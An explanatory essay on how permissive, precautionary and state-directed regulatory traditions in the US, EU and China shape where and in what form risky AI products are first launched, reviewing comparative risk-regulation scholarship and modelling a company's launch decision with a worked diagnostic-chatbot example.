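# How national regulatory cultures shape where and how risky AI is first deployed

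## What is a regulatory culture, and what counts as first deployment?

A regulatory culture is a country's lasting habits in judging and handling risk, including how much evidence its officials want, when they want it, and whom they trust to weigh it. Scholars use the idea to explain why two governments can reach opposite decisions about the same product, such as a genetically modified maize seed. AI companies can often choose where to launch, so if national habits differ and companies respond to the difference, people in some countries will encounter risky AI earlier than people in others. "Risky AI" means systems whose failure or misuse can cause serious harm, such as driverless cars, diagnostic software, biometric surveillance and the most capable general models.

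The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the United States market-driven, the European Union rights-oriented and China state-led. Xiaotong Sun's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, from the University of Turku, draws on this scheme. These labels describe what each government values, but sorting countries by procedure helps more in predicting where a product will appear. In a permissive tradition, companies may sell or use a product without asking first, and courts, recalls and fines deal with any harm afterwards. In a precautionary tradition, the state may restrict a product, or demand evidence of safety, before anyone has shown that it does harm. In a state-directed tradition, the state chooses which firms, places and uses go first, and can speed them up or stop them by administrative order.

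### Three tests on one product

A hypothetical chatbot diagnoses skin complaints. A user sends a photograph of a mole, and the chatbot replies either that the mole is harmless or that a doctor should see it. Its worst error is to tell someone with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, that the mole is harmless.

Regulatory cultures differ in who must prove what. In a permissive culture, the developer doesn't have to prove the chatbot is safe before releasing it. A patient whose cancer the chatbot missed has to show that the developer was careless or the product defective, and also that the bad advice made the outcome worse, which is hard when the disease might have been fatal anyway. A precautionary culture puts the burden on the developer, who might have to produce a study comparing the chatbot with dermatologists. A developer in a state-directed system may also have to prove something in advance,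 but the authority decides what, and it need not be medical safety. A chatbot could miss melanomas and still pass China's pre-release tests for public generative models, which deal largely with politically sensitive content (Sheehan, 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*).

Regulatory cultures also differ in timing. Prior approval requires permission before a product is sold or used, while liability after harm requires payment of damages or penalties once the product has caused injury or loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people a month use the chatbot, 200 of them have melanoma, and it misses 30 of those cases. If a missed melanoma takes a year to come to light, the chatbot will have falsely reassured about 360 people before the first lawsuit. A year-long study before launch would have prevented that, but it would also have kept the chatbot from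 the 2,040 people whose melanomas it would have caught that year, some of whom would otherwise have ignored the mole. Which loss is bigger depends on what those people would have done without the chatbot and on how quickly harm becomes apparent. When a driverless car hits someone, the harm is public and its date is known, so liability can start to take effect within days.

The last test is who decides. In the permissive case, the developer decides to launch, and a judge or jury may decide later whether that was acceptable. In the state-directed case, a ministry or city government decides. In the precautionary case, European practice is mixed, and the decision does not always rest with an agency. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before launch, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines as demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For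 some products, an outside organisation called a notified body does the checking. For most high-risk systems, the provider typically checks its own work, according to a guide by Standard Intelligence, so a private company can still make the decision even when the law requires a check before launch.

No country passes all three tests cleanly, so a tradition is best read as the tool a government turns to first. China, for example, also has liability after harm. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the Supreme People's Court wants proof of fault before a provider of generative software has to pay, and applies a harsher standard to AI with a physical body.

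### A national habit and a sector's rule

National traditions matter less when the skin chatbot example is applied to real countries. The United States is broadly permissive, but its Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices before sale, and diagnostic software can count as a device. Someone who knew only the country's general approach would therefore guess wrongly about the chatbot. China's medical products regulator covers AI in healthcare. In the EU, the chatbot would face medical device law and eventually the AI Act as well. Industry lobbied for an exemption from having to comply with both, and Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) reports that machinery makers got one but medical device makers did not.

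If the developer relabels the same software as a general assistant that also answers questions about moles, an American launch may need no approval, but a Chinese one still has to go through the checks on public generative AI. National habit seems to matter most in cases like this, where no sector's rule clearly applies, and new AI products often start out in that position.

Some scholars doubt that the habits are as coherent as the labels suggest. Wenlong Li, whose criticism Sun also discusses, argues that such typologies miss both the fights between domestic interests and the gap between written rules and enforcement. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes China as a hybrid that combines central guidance with considerable provincial control and fierce local competition. The paper also notes that China, like the United States, writes laws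 for particular uses, while the EU prefers one general law.

In the second part of the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, Sun argues that industry and institutions, as well as values, shaped the American, European and Chinese approaches, citing technology lobbying in Washington, Europe's reliance on small firms, and joint rulemaking by several Chinese ministries. If Sun is right, some differences that seem cultural come from economic interests, which can change within a few years.

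### The forms of first deployment

First deployment is the first use of a system on or among real people outside a closed test, whether by sale, pilot or restricted access. Legal definitions differ from this one. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "placing on the market" under the AI Act as the first supply of a system or model in the EU, paid or free. "Putting into service" includes a provider's own use of a system. The Act exempts research and testing before either point, but its text, as kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes testing in real-world conditions from that exemption.

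The earliest form is usually a company's own internal use. For the skin chatbot, this carries little risk because the few employees who try it know it may be wrong. For a highly capable general model, it can be the most worrying form, because a model that writes its developer's code has access to valuable systems, and people outside the company may not know it exists. Few legal rules cover internal use. China's generative AI rules exclude research and development that the public cannot access. The EU's "own use" wording covers AI systems, but its rules for general-purpose models apply when a model is placed on the market, so they may not cover a model used only by its developer's staff. California is an exception, because its frontier AI law calls for large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

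The next stage is a closed trial with outsiders. Volunteers agree to take part, and a dermatologist rechecks every photograph, so most errors do no damage. But the volunteers may not resemble the public; a trial on mostly pale skin reveals little about how the chatbot handles dark skin. EU law has a version of this called the regulatory sandbox, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur defines as a controlled framework for developing and testing a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision.

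A pilot zone is a district or city where a government allows a technology before allowing it elsewhere. China often uses pilot zones. Keeping the technology inside the zone limits how many people a failure can hurt. But people there haven't necessarily agreed to the trial (a pedestrian cannot opt out of the robotaxis on her street), and robotaxis with a good record on wide, dry roads may do worse in a crowded old town.

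Trusted access, in which a developer releases a model only to organisations it has selected, guards mainly against misuse. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that Anthropic chose it in April 2026 for its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Skilled users also make fewer naive mistakes. But the model could still be stolen or misused by a rogue insider, and the arrangement raises a question of fairness, since organisations that aren't selected don't get the same help repairing their software.

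Sale or release to the public exposes the most people to the widest range of uses, including malicious ones. A developer can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

These differences complicate any claim that a country was "first". One country may have had a model in its laboratories for months while another was the first to sell it, and different people were at risk in each case.

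### AI law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sorts uses by risk. It bans a few, sets heavy duties for "high-risk" ones and mainly requires transparency from others. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, policing and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to delays in setting up the national bodies meant to oversee the checks. Europe's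 best-known precautionary AI law therefore does not yet require proof of safety before a high-risk system is launched, though older laws on devices and personal data still apply. General-purpose models do not need a licence either, but their providers must document them, and providers of the largest models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, but some states have passed their own AI laws. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, all three require large developers to assess severe risks, plan how to reduce them and publish the plan. Illinois also requires outside evaluation. All three laws define a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, so a single missed melanoma would fall far below the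 threshold.

Washington has mostly pushed the other way. President Trump's order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. This stance became less settled after Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of releasing such models only after they had been "proven safe". The order that Trump signed in June 2026 was milder. It invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, and it disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Ten days later the government took a strongly state-directed step,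 using an export control directive to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and a sister model, Fable. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have since drafted a bill with a power to block unsafe models, a duty of care for developers and an override of state laws. If enacted, the bill would move the country some way from its usual approach.

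China has no single AI law either, and the government has published no official draft of one. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists separate measures for recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media and generative AI (2023), content labels (2025), and ethics review and human-like companions (2026). The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, leads on most of them. Each measure has its own scope. The companion rules, for example, exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants that involve no lasting emotional exchange, as the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 reported in *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) describes officials stepping in once an application starts to cause concrete social trouble. This lets them fix problems quickly, but a new kind of product can reach users before anyone has written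 a rule for it, so China may be more permissive toward such products than its reputation suggests.

Britain and Japan are mixed cases. Britain has no general AI statute and leaves most AI to existing regulators, yet its Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires government authorisation before self-driving cars can be deployed. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 imposes no fines, but diagnostic software and fully driverless services need permission before they can be deployed there.

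### The two claims to test

The first claim is that a country's regulatory tradition predicts where risky AI is first deployed, and in what form. If it holds, public sales should begin early in permissive countries and late in precautionary ones, and state-directed countries should favour pilot zones. The claim would be weakened if companies launched at home regardless of the rules, or if the rules for each sector explained the pattern just as well without culture.

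The other claim, that tradition predicts safety, is harder to test. A country that gets a product two years late may receive a version that was fixed after it harmed people elsewhere, in which case its own regulators deserve little credit for its clean record. Countries that require incident reports will also appear to have more incidents. A fair comparison would measure harm per use for the same version of a product, deployed in the same form. It would also have to count the people harmed by waiting for the product, and hardly anyone keeps records of them.

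## Do countries treat risk consistently enough to have a regulatory culture?

Both claims assume that a country handles one risk much as it handles another. If American officials are strict about tobacco and relaxed about beef hormones for reasons peculiar to tobacco and beef, then a forecaster learns very little from knowing that a product will launch in America. Scholars have argued about this for some forty years, mostly by comparing the United States with Europe. The best-known accounts of national difference are David Vogel's, on how strict the rules are; Sheila Jasanoff's, on what makes a public believe an expert; and Robert Kagan's, on the American habit of settling policy in court.

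### Vogel: Europe and America trade places

Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that American health, safety and environmental rules tended to be stricter than European ones between 1960 and 1990, and that European rules have tended to be stricter since. *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Vogel, 2003) documents the earlier period at length. Congress passed a law in 1970 requiring catalytic converters on new cars, and the EU followed in 1989. Congress also made drug approval much slower after the thalidomide scandal, and during the 1960s British patients got nearly four times as many new medicines as American patients did. Vogel also cites a 1983 study of terminals for liquefied gas, which found that California's criteria would have ruled out the site Britain chose in Scotland, while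 Britain's criteria would have allowed every proposed Californian site, including Los Angeles harbour.

In most examples after about 1990, Europe was instead the stricter regulator. The EU banned hormones in beef and restricted genetically modified crops, while the United States allowed both. In 1999 the European Commission banned certain plastic softeners in soft toys, while American officials only advised companies to use less of them.

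Vogel's 2003 explanation starts with scandals in Europe. British officials insisted for years that mad cow disease posed no danger to people, then in 1996 announced ten human cases of a related brain disease, which they said was probably caused by exposure to infected cattle. French officials let haemophiliacs receive blood contaminated with HIV, and more than 1,000 deaths followed. Regulators call such mistakes false negatives, meaning that they judged a risk acceptable and were wrong. After several of these, Europeans came to want rules that erred toward caution. American officials had had more trouble with false positives, which are restrictions on things that prove fairly harmless.

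By 2012 Vogel attributed the divergence between the US and Europe to three causes. First, public alarm about risks was greater in Europe. Second, policymakers' preferences diverged because regulation became a partisan issue in Washington in the 1990s, while many European conservatives continued to support strict standards. Third, American courts and agencies increasingly wanted a formal risk assessment before a new rule was adopted, whereas the EU adopted the precautionary principle, which lets officials restrict a product while its risks are still uncertain.

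Vogel argued in a 1986 book that countries have distinct styles of regulation, but he later concluded that Europe had adopted much of the style he once called American. A regulatory tradition that lasts twenty or thirty years can still help predict where a company will launch next year. But a few bad scandals seem to be enough to end one, and a serious AI accident could presumably do the same.

### Jasanoff and Kagan: who gets believed, and who gets to object

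Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, asks why people in one country accept an expert finding that people in another would reject. She argues that each public has its own expectations about how the state should produce, test and use knowledge, which she calls civic epistemologies (*Civic Epistemologies*). According to Jasanoff (2022), in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, experts serve a government by describing the problem, combining conflicting views of it, and bridging the gap between what is known and what the decision requires. Americans like experts with formal credentials and open contests between opposing sides, even though these contests are hard to end. Many European countries are more comfortable with closed negotiations among experts who represent different economic and political interests, and these more often end in agreement about the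 facts. On this account, an institution has authority only while it reaches its findings in a way that its public recognises, so an agency that copies a foreign procedure may produce results that nobody trusts.

Suppose a study shows that the skin chatbot from the previous section misses 15% of melanomas. On Jasanoff's account, an American agency would publish the study, let the developer and its critics attack it, and expect someone to contest the outcome. A European ministry might settle on an acceptable miss rate in a closed meeting of dermatologists, insurers and manufacturers. The agency and the ministry could easily arrive at the same rate. Her theory describes how officials reach a decision and doesn't predict how strict it will be. *Science, Knowledge, Power & Politics*, a STEPS Centre report of a talk in which she compared the United States, Britain and Germany, records that she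 insisted she was not trying to label the three countries.

In *Do Lawyers Cause Adversarial Legalism?*, Kagan (1993) calls the American way of governing through lawsuits "adversarial legalism" and defines it by three features. First, people with a grievance invoke formal legal rights and threaten to go to court. Second, they and their lawyers gather the evidence and drive the case, whereas in much of Western Europe a judge would. Third, the outcome is hard to predict, which gives people a reason to fight the case.

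In Kagan's account, Americans and Europeans both came to expect protection from injury, discrimination and pollution during the twentieth century. Europeans built large bureaucracies to provide it. Americans distrusted big government and high taxes, and their constitution splits authority among many bodies, so the federal government could not simply give local officials orders. Legislators and high courts instead gave citizens and advocacy groups the right to sue officials and companies that broke the rules. Kagan thinks lawyers help to keep this system going but did not create it. In a later interview, The Regulatory Review's *Regulation in a Litigious State*, he names mistrust of government bureaucracy as the most important factor.

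The Niskanen Center retells one of Kagan's cases, a fight over dredging. Agencies rejected plans that other agencies had accepted, courts overturned other courts' approvals, and for years nobody had the authority to settle the dispute. Kagan and Lee Axelrad's *Regulatory Encounters* (2000) studied how ten multinational companies dealt with parallel rules in the United States, Japan, Canada and Europe. According to its publisher, University of California Press, the studies indicate that the American system costs companies more and delays them longer.

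"Permissive" describes only part of the American system. A developer may not need anyone's permission to start, but a rival, a city or a campaign group may still be able to tie the product up in court afterwards. A company that expects such lawsuits will take them into account when planning an American launch.

Scholars disagree about whether the difference will last. Kagan thought entrenched legal cultures would keep adversarial legalism out of Europe. In *Kagan the Comparativist* (The Regulatory Review, 2013), the political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen writes that he and Kagan never fully agreed on this. *The Same Only Different*, a reply to Kagan, goes further and argues that economic and cultural forces are pushing the legal systems of all developed Western countries in the same direction.

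### A random sample of risks

Vogel chose his own cases, as most researchers in this field do, and studying mainly famous disputes may give a distorted picture. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tried to avoid this in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* by choosing risks at random.

Researchers collected 403 published lists of risks, mostly from academic research on what people worry about. After dropping risks specific to places outside Europe and the United States and merging near-duplicates, they had 2,878 distinct risks, from nuclear power to police work, and drew a sample of 100. Two researchers then looked for the major rules on each risk and scored every year from 1970 to 2004. A year got +1 if Europe's rules were stricter, −1 if America's were, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers couldn't tell. For example, if America was stricter on a risk for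 the first 20 years and the two were equal for the other 15, that risk would average −0.57. The researchers also rated their confidence in each score from 0 to 3, so badly documented years count for less in the weighted results.

On a scale from −1 to +1, the average over all risks and years was +0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them. Neither figure differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Europe gained ground after about 1990, but by 2004 it led by less than 0.1. Between the first five years and the last five, the average moved by 0.06 with the weights and 0.12 without, as it would if 3% to 6% of risks had switched sides and the rest had stayed put.

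The individual risks followed very different paths:

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or some other complex pattern | 12 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |

A side can become "relatively stricter" just by catching up with the other. Only five of the 21 risks in the European row went from stricter American rules to stricter European ones, as Vogel describes, and one risk went the opposite way. When Hammitt and colleagues divided the risks into types, America was stricter in all of the few types where the difference looked statistically significant (alcohol, tobacco and drugs; recreation; and, without the weights, pollution).

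These numbers have weaknesses, most of which Hammitt and colleagues acknowledge. They scored laws as written, so a country that passes a tough law and never enforces it counts as strict. They gave every risk equal weight, however many people it kills, and a slightly tighter limit counts as much as a ban. They treated missing information as a tie, and found no rules on either side for 12 of the 33 risks they scored as equal. Many comparisons were hard to score. For example, the EU's standard for ozone in the air set a lower limit than America's but allowed 26 breaches a year instead of one, and nobody can tell which is tougher without daily ozone readings.

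The errors bias the results in different directions. Counting gaps as ties hides real differences. A team based in America found old American rules more easily than old European ones, which would make the United States look too strict in the 1970s and exaggerate Europe's later rise. The two scorers also differed by about 0.10 on average, roughly the size of Europe's lead in 2004. But both found the same slight European rise after 1990, so I would trust its direction more than its size.

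For each risk, Hammitt and colleagues looked for the most precautionary country in Europe, and they used American state law where it was stricter than federal law. The scores therefore compare the strictest rules on each continent, while a company looking for an easy launch wants the most lenient. Two continents could tie on this scale even if only one of them contained a place with hardly any rules.

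### Typical risks and famous ones

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, thinks the usual contrast between American and European attitudes to risk is a stereotype. In *Whose Precaution After All?*, Wiener (2003) argues that both sides are often highly precautionary but worry about different things. Americans acted earlier or more strictly on fine particles in the air, terrorism, and the danger of spreading mad cow disease through donated blood. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) add that the United States was more precautionary about tobacco, and Europe about beef hormones, genetically modified food, chemicals and climate change. Medical devices, which Europe regulated less strictly, also fit this pattern. Wiener and colleagues attribute each difference to the particular crisis and institutions involved rather than to a general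 national attitude.

They also dispute Vogel's explanation of the shift. If formal cost-benefit tests made America less precautionary after 1990, the decline should have started sooner, because Presidents Carter and Reagan had introduced such tests at least a decade earlier. In 1980, a Supreme Court ruling on benzene also required the workplace safety agency to prove a "significant risk" before regulating. The EU began assessing the impact of its own rules in 2001, which should have narrowed the gap. The objection seems right to me about legal tests, but it doesn't address Vogel's other two causes, public alarm and party politics.

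According to Wiener and colleagues, Vogel replied that he was studying only important risks caused mainly by business, and that he judged importance by cost, political prominence and the size of the harm. He suggested that weighting the sample by importance would show a bigger shift towards European strictness. Wiener and colleagues rechecked their 100 risks and found that business had caused at least 80 of them, directly or indirectly. All five full reversals were in that group, but they made up only 6% of it. They also answered that tobacco and fine particles arguably cause the most deaths of any risks in either book, and that America has been stricter on both since 1990.

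The recount deals with "caused by business" fairly well but not with "prominent", because Wiener and colleagues did not rank the 100 risks by how much political attention they got. That gap matters for AI. Seventeen of the risks were occupational and another eight were recreational, and a robotaxi has little in common with most of those. It is a new and highly visible product from a large company, which makes it more like genetically modified food. I think Vogel's instinct is sound here.

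His method has its own problem, though. Some risks become famous because Europe and America disagree about them. The dispute over beef hormones went to the World Trade Organization, and risks that both sides regulate the same way rarely get that kind of attention. A researcher who picks well-known transatlantic cases will therefore tend to find differences, whatever the typical case looks like.

The random sample is the better guide to how much two rules usually differ, while the case studies are more useful for explaining why a particular government changed its position. Neither was designed to isolate new technologies. A test closer to AI, which neither side in this debate ran, would list products that were new and commercially important when they appeared, draw from that list at random, and compare when each became legal to sell.

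I think the evidence on strictness favours Wiener. If a risk is new and the country is European, there is only slight reason to expect a tougher rule. Vogel and Wiener agree that fixed national attitudes to risk cannot explain what happened, because the rules changed too much. The scores have no bearing on Jasanoff's and Kagan's arguments about procedure. Two countries can set the same limit, one through an official's order and the other through ten years of litigation, and Hammitt and colleagues would rate them equally strict. Habits of procedure may well be steadier than levels of strictness, although nobody has tested this on a random sample. They probably also matter more for first deployment, because a company that needs permission has to wait even if it is granted.

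### Do attitudes to risk drive the rules?

Weber and Ancker (2010), in *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe*, reviewed the psychological research and found that countries differ in how large people think a risk is. Once people agree on its size, their willingness to take it varies much less.

In a 1998 experiment, Elke Weber and C. K. Hsee asked people in China, the United States, Germany and Poland how risky some financial investments were and how much they would pay for them. Chinese respondents saw the least risk and would pay the most, while Americans saw the most risk and would pay the least. The Germans were closer to the Chinese than to the Americans. When Weber and Hsee controlled for perceived risk, the national differences in what respondents would pay disappeared.

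Weber and Hsee's explanation is that a Chinese investor who loses money can expect help from relatives and friends, which makes the loss smaller. If so, the effect should disappear where family can't help, and in a follow-up experiment it did. Chinese participants took more risk than Americans with money, but not when choosing between a safe and a provocative essay topic, or between a painkiller with a known effect and an unpredictable one. Attitudes to investing are therefore a poor guide to how a country's patients would feel about a diagnostic chatbot.

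History also affects how people perceive risk. Japanese students regarded nuclear hazards as old and familiar, unlike American students, and the researchers attributed this to the atomic bombings of 1945. Perceptions also differ widely within countries. In the United States, well-educated and well-paid conservative white men see markedly smaller risks than almost everyone else, so it is hard to define a single American attitude. People who trust their institutions less tend to see more danger, although a study of Sweden, Spain, Britain and France found only a fairly weak link.

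It is unclear how far public perceptions of risk shape law. Weber and Ancker say only that precautionary rules may partly reflect these perceptions, and they call for more research. LSE's *Book Review* (2012) of Vogel's book accepts that public opinion guided politicians in his cases but criticizes him for underplaying the role of business lobbies, especially on air pollution. Events that officials caused can also change public perceptions. After the mad cow scandal, for instance, the share of Britons strongly opposed to genetically modified food rose from 29% to 40% in two years.

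The simple theory that public nervousness leads to strict rules doesn't explain AI regulation well. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Europe fits the theory, but the United States has no general requirement for approval before release, even though its public is on the nervous side. China is also a poor fit if its people share the region's enthusiasm, because public chatbots there have to pass official tests before release. Rules might even shape attitudes, with people feeling calmer about AI where they believe the state has checked it.

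Kagan's history suggests that regulatory culture is better understood as a difference in institutions than in attitudes to risk. Americans and Europeans wanted similar protection, but American institutions turned that demand into lawsuits, while European ones turned it into bureaucracy. American worry about AI might likewise lead to court cases and state laws long before it leads to a federal licence.

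### The missing country

China is almost absent from this literature. Vogel compares the United States with Europe, and Jasanoff adds detail on Britain and Germany. Kagan and Axelrad's ten case studies include Japan but not China. Hammitt and colleagues searched only English-language sources and deleted 887 entries, 7% of those they had collected, because they concerned other regions. The psychologists did study Chinese respondents, but mainly on gambles and investments, and a business student's valuation of a risky share is poor evidence of how a Chinese ministry will treat driverless buses.

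The label "state-directed" therefore rests on much less evidence than the transatlantic labels do. Nobody in this debate drew a hundred Chinese risks at random and checked whether officials handled them alike. Chun and colleagues describe provinces that compete with each other, which would make such a study harder because the strictest and most lenient places in China may differ as much as two countries do. For now, the claim that China handles risky products consistently has to rest on studies of particular industries, the kind of evidence that made Europe and America look further apart than they were.

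## How does a company decide where to launch first?

A country's regulatory habits affect where a product appears only if they change what a company expects to gain or lose by launching there. The company has to estimate what the product will earn, how long permission will take, what compliance will cost, and how much it will lose if someone gets hurt. For a product that will be obsolete in 24 months, the value of launching in a given place is:

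V = m(24 − d) − C − pL

In this formula, m is the monthly profit, d the number of months spent waiting for permission, C the cost of complying with the rules, p the chance of serious harm, and L what that harm would cost the company in damages, fines and lost customers. L excludes victims' losses that the company never compensates.

Precautionary countries tend to have a high d and a high C. Permissive countries keep both low and rely on pL to make companies careful. In a state-directed country, the authorities can set d at zero for one company and turn its rival away, so V depends on the company as well as the country.

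### A worked example

Suppose the skin chatbot's developer is considering two imaginary countries. All figures are invented, and money is in millions of dollars.

| | Permissive country | Precautionary country |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit (m) | 1 | 2 |
| Months waiting for permission (d) | 0 | 9 |
| Compliance cost (C) | 1 | 6 |
| Chance of serious harm (p) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Cost of that harm to the company (L) | 60 | 40 |
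| Value of launching (V) | 17 | 22 |

In the permissive country, the chatbot earns 24 over its life. The developer spends 1 on compliance and expects to lose 6 to harm, which leaves 17. The precautionary country has more customers, so 15 months of sales there bring in 30. Subtracting 6 for compliance and 2 for expected harm leaves 22.

The developer still launches first in the permissive country, because it can sell there while it waits for permission in the other. The order of launches depends mainly on d, while V determines whether a launch is worthwhile. A list of first launches can therefore make permissive countries look more attractive to companies than they are.

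Waiting is the largest cost in the precautionary country. Nine months without sales cost the developer 18, compared with 6 for compliance. A regulator that answered in three months would save the developer 12, twice as much as one that abolished every compliance cost but still took nine months.

Delay matters even more for products with short lives, and AI companies often replace a model within a year. If the chatbot lasted only 12 months, the developer would get three months of sales in the precautionary country, worth 6. That would just cover compliance and leave nothing for expected harm, so the developer would skip that country unless permission there also covered the next version.

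Liability can also keep a company out of a country. If a few large jury awards raised L in the permissive country from 60 to 240, V would fall to −1, and the developer would launch only in the precautionary country. The permissive country could then get the chatbot later than the precautionary country, or never, even though it has no approval process and the precautionary country has a slow one.

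This threat works less well on small companies. A start-up with assets of 50 can't lose more than 50, however large the award, so it would still value the permissive launch at 18. A richer company might respond by testing more. If a trial costing 10 cut p to 0.02, V would recover to about 8, and the company would have chosen to run much the same study that a precautionary regulator demands. Real cases of liability preventing a launch are hard to find, partly because companies rarely announce products they decided not to sell.

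### What the formula leaves out

OpenAI faced a decision like this with ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot that can draw on a user's medical records and fitness data. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) offered early access in January to users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The announcement gave no reason for the exclusions, but Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) put them down to local regulations that require extra compliance measures. In the United States, by contrast, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, doesn't apply to consumer products like this one, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*

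In the formula, C and probably d were lower outside Europe. But that can't explain why only Americans could connect their medical records. OpenAI relied for that feature on a partner, b.well, whose network connects to American healthcare providers. It would have needed similar arrangements in Brazil or India, however relaxed the rules there were. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the wider July launch, which was for American users. Notebookcheck reported that the feature was still blocked in the EU, Switzerland and Britain, and that a user had sued OpenAI the day before over dangerous health advice. OpenAI evidently launched at home despite the threat of such lawsuits.

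Most companies have practical reasons to start at home. They know the language, their engineers are close enough to fix problems quickly, and they already have the data and business contacts. This makes the effect of regulation hard to measure, because many leading AI developers are American and the United States is broadly permissive. If OpenAI launches there first, its choice may have little to do with American law. A company that launched abroad before launching at home, or one that skipped several lenient countries, would be more informative about the effect of regulation.

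The first launch also changes the value of the second. If customers in the permissive country expose faults that the developer then fixes, p might fall by half in the precautionary country, raising V there from 22 to 23. That is a small gain for the developer and possibly a large one for its later customers, but the first customers bear the risk. A scandal in the first country could instead lower V in the second by scaring off customers or prompting the regulator to ask for another study.

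Finally, the company may not know what a rule means. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the precautionary regulator will refuse permission after the company has spent 6 on compliance. The expected value then falls from 22 to 15. If the company expects a court or regulator to settle the question soon, it may prefer to wait and let a competitor pay for the test case. This uncertainty can delay a launch even when the rule turns out to be mild.

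### Comply, evade or leave

The formula treats the rules as fixed, but governments and companies also respond to each other. In a 2025 ProMarket article, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game with several moves. The government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies decide whether to comply with the rules or evade them. The government can then tolerate evasion or enforce the rules more strictly, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. Companies can also withdraw from the market.

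Within one country, the game can end in four ways. There may be no regulation. Companies may adapt their products to comply with local law. Some companies may comply while others evade the law without being punished. Or companies may leave, as Google left China rather than accept its censorship laws.

Evading the rules can be more profitable than complying. Suppose the chatbot's developer launches in the precautionary country at once, without permission and without spending anything on compliance. Nobody has checked the product, so p stays at 0.10. The launch is worth 44, twice as much as a compliant one, so compliance is the better choice only if the expected penalty for evasion exceeds 22. If the regulator catches only one evader in four, the fine has to be more than 88, or an order has to stop sales early enough to cost the developer as much.

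South Korean law requires websites to get users' consent before tracking them. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, found that 76% of the sites popular in South Korea connected to at least one tracker, but only 1.8% showed a cookie banner. A site can comply without showing a banner, so the figures don't prove that every site without one broke the law. But they suggest that a strict law with modest enforcement may change little about how companies launch.

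A company that doesn't want to evade the rules still has several options besides full compliance, such as removing the feature that causes the trouble. After driver-assistance rules were revised in 2018, Tesla used a software update to cut back Autopilot in Europe but left its cars elsewhere unchanged (Siegmann and Anderljung, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). The chatbot's developer could similarly offer general advice about moles in the precautionary country but refuse to assess photographs. Its monthly profit would fall, but it might avoid the nine-month wait.

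Another option is to delay the launch, which keeps the others open. The company can sell elsewhere, watch how regulators treat its competitors, and comply later if the market still seems worth the cost. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* documents delayed and withheld model releases. It attributes most of them mainly to regulation, especially unclear data protection rules, and some to shortages of computing power, missing language support or unfinished products. A company can also move its testing or headquarters to a more lenient place, but it remains subject to the law where its customers live.

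Leaving a country makes sense only when V is negative. In the worked example, the developer would lose 22 by leaving the precautionary country, so the government there could reasonably treat a threat to leave as a bluff. The threat is more believable when compliance would use up most of the profit, or when a bad precedent could hurt the company more than losing one market.

Companies can also try to change the rules. Lancieri and colleagues call this regulatory capture when it pulls the rules away from the public interest. They argue that the French AI company Mistral partly achieved it in the EU, and that technology companies blocked enforcement of Europe's data protection law by capturing Ireland's privacy regulator. If they are right, d and C partly reflect companies' past success in lobbying.

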